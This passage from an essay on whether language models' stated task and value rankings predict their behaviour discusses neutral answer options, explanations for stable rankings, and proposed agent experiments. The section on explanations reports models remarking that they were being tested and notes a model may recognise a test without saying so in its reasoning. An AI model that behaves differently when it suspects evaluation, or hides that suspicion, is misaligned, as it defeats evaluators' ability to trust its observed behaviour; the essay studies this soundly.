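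All three models date from the first half of 2025, and the sessions took place that July, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. Someone repeating the experiment could fill the rooms with tasks ranked at the top, middle and bottom of a tournament, charge for each task instead of each entry, and give the model a budget that runs out.

### When the question allows a neutral answer

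The format of the questions can also cause a gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices. *Mind the Gap* compares 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with rankings based on their choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. The paper studies values rather than tasks, but the effect of question format could apply to both.

| Question about values | Dilemma | Correlation between the two rankings |
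|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | Must choose | Mostly higher |
| May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | May answer "Equal" or "Depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the question about values allowed a neutral answer. With only 16 values, each figure could easily be off by 0.3 or more, but the correlation rose in most of the other models too. A model that must choose will pick something even when its preference is weak, and those picks add noise to the stated ranking. Leaving them out keeps the model's stronger priorities.

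Neutral answers in the dilemmas have the opposite effect because they leave too little data. If a model answers "Depends" 95% of the time, 3,000 dilemmas yield only 150 choices for ranking 16 values. The low correlations in the last row may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model acts on its stated values, though they do suggest that many models have no firm order of values to act on in these dilemmas.

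Forcing a model to choose may also explain part of the gap between the tasks it names and the tasks it does. An experimenter could let the model answer "no preference" when it only has to name a task, require a choice when it has to do one, and report how many pairs remain after dropping the neutral answers.

The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking, and it made Claude models' choices match less well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in strategic games. When models answered one-off questions designed to measure preferences, they gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than their moves in the games implied.

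### Four explanations for a stable ranking

Suppose a model's task ranking is consistent and survives rewording. At least four explanations are possible, and several could be true at once:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model has preferences that guide its behaviour | Among harmless tasks, rank predicts persistence and costs paid when the prompt doesn't ask about preferences |
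| The model is playing a character | A new character changes both the ranking and the behaviour |
| Training taught the model to refuse some requests | Rank stops predicting behaviour once the harmful tasks are gone |
| The model recognises a test | Its choices change when the same tasks arrive as ordinary work |

Gemma-3-27B's ranking changed almost completely under an evil character, so characters clearly affect rankings. The "world-class" prompt suggests that they affect effort too. These results don't show whether a preference belongs to the underlying model, because the ordinary assistant may itself be a character. A ranking that persisted across many characters would be better evidence that it does.

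Trained refusal explains the bottom of a ranking well. It could also explain why harmful outcomes led to worse writing and why some donation questions led to refusals. It explains much less well why a model would rather invent a language than write a vocabulary list, since neither task is harmful.

It is harder to assess whether models recognize that they are being tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 once wrote that two harmful requests were there to test it. Opus 4 often suggested that it was in a test during Tagliabue and Dung's pilot sessions, but stopped doing so in the main experiment, which used different letters. A reader of *do llms have desires* objected that the models could probably tell that the writing competition was fake, and so would have no reason to try harder for the prize.

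The researcher replied that harmful outcomes had changed the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion and more often treated the offer as real. The first point is weaker than it seems, because a model trained not to help with biological weapons might write a worse essay for such a cause even if it thought the competition was fictional. The second is better evidence, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

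### The case for taking choices seriously

Defenders of tournaments can answer that choosing is a form of behaviour. A model that must do the task it picks has acted on its ranking, and a model that recommends one charity over another has affected the user. On this view, the null results for effort are expected, because training determines how well a model works but leaves it some discretion over what it works on or recommends. Preferences should therefore appear in those choices. The very high correlations for donation advice fit this account, as does the setup that lets models move freely between rooms.

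This is a good argument against dismissing rankings for failing to predict effort, and it can be tested. If rankings matter wherever a model has discretion, they should predict what an agent does with a list of jobs when nobody asks what it prefers.

To test this, an experimenter could give an agent 20 harmless tasks of similar length and enough time for ten, with no instruction about which to do first. The tasks should be equally urgent and useful to the user, and the experimenter should shuffle the list between runs. The experimenter would correlate each task's tournament score with how often the agent completed it. With 20 tasks, a correlation below about 0.44 could be due to chance. In a second version, the experimenter could tell the agent that low-ranked tasks earn the user slightly more, and raise the difference until the agent switches to them. If the scores predicted neither which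 tasks the agent completed nor when it switched, the defence would be much weaker, because the ranking would describe little beyond how models answer the tournament's question.
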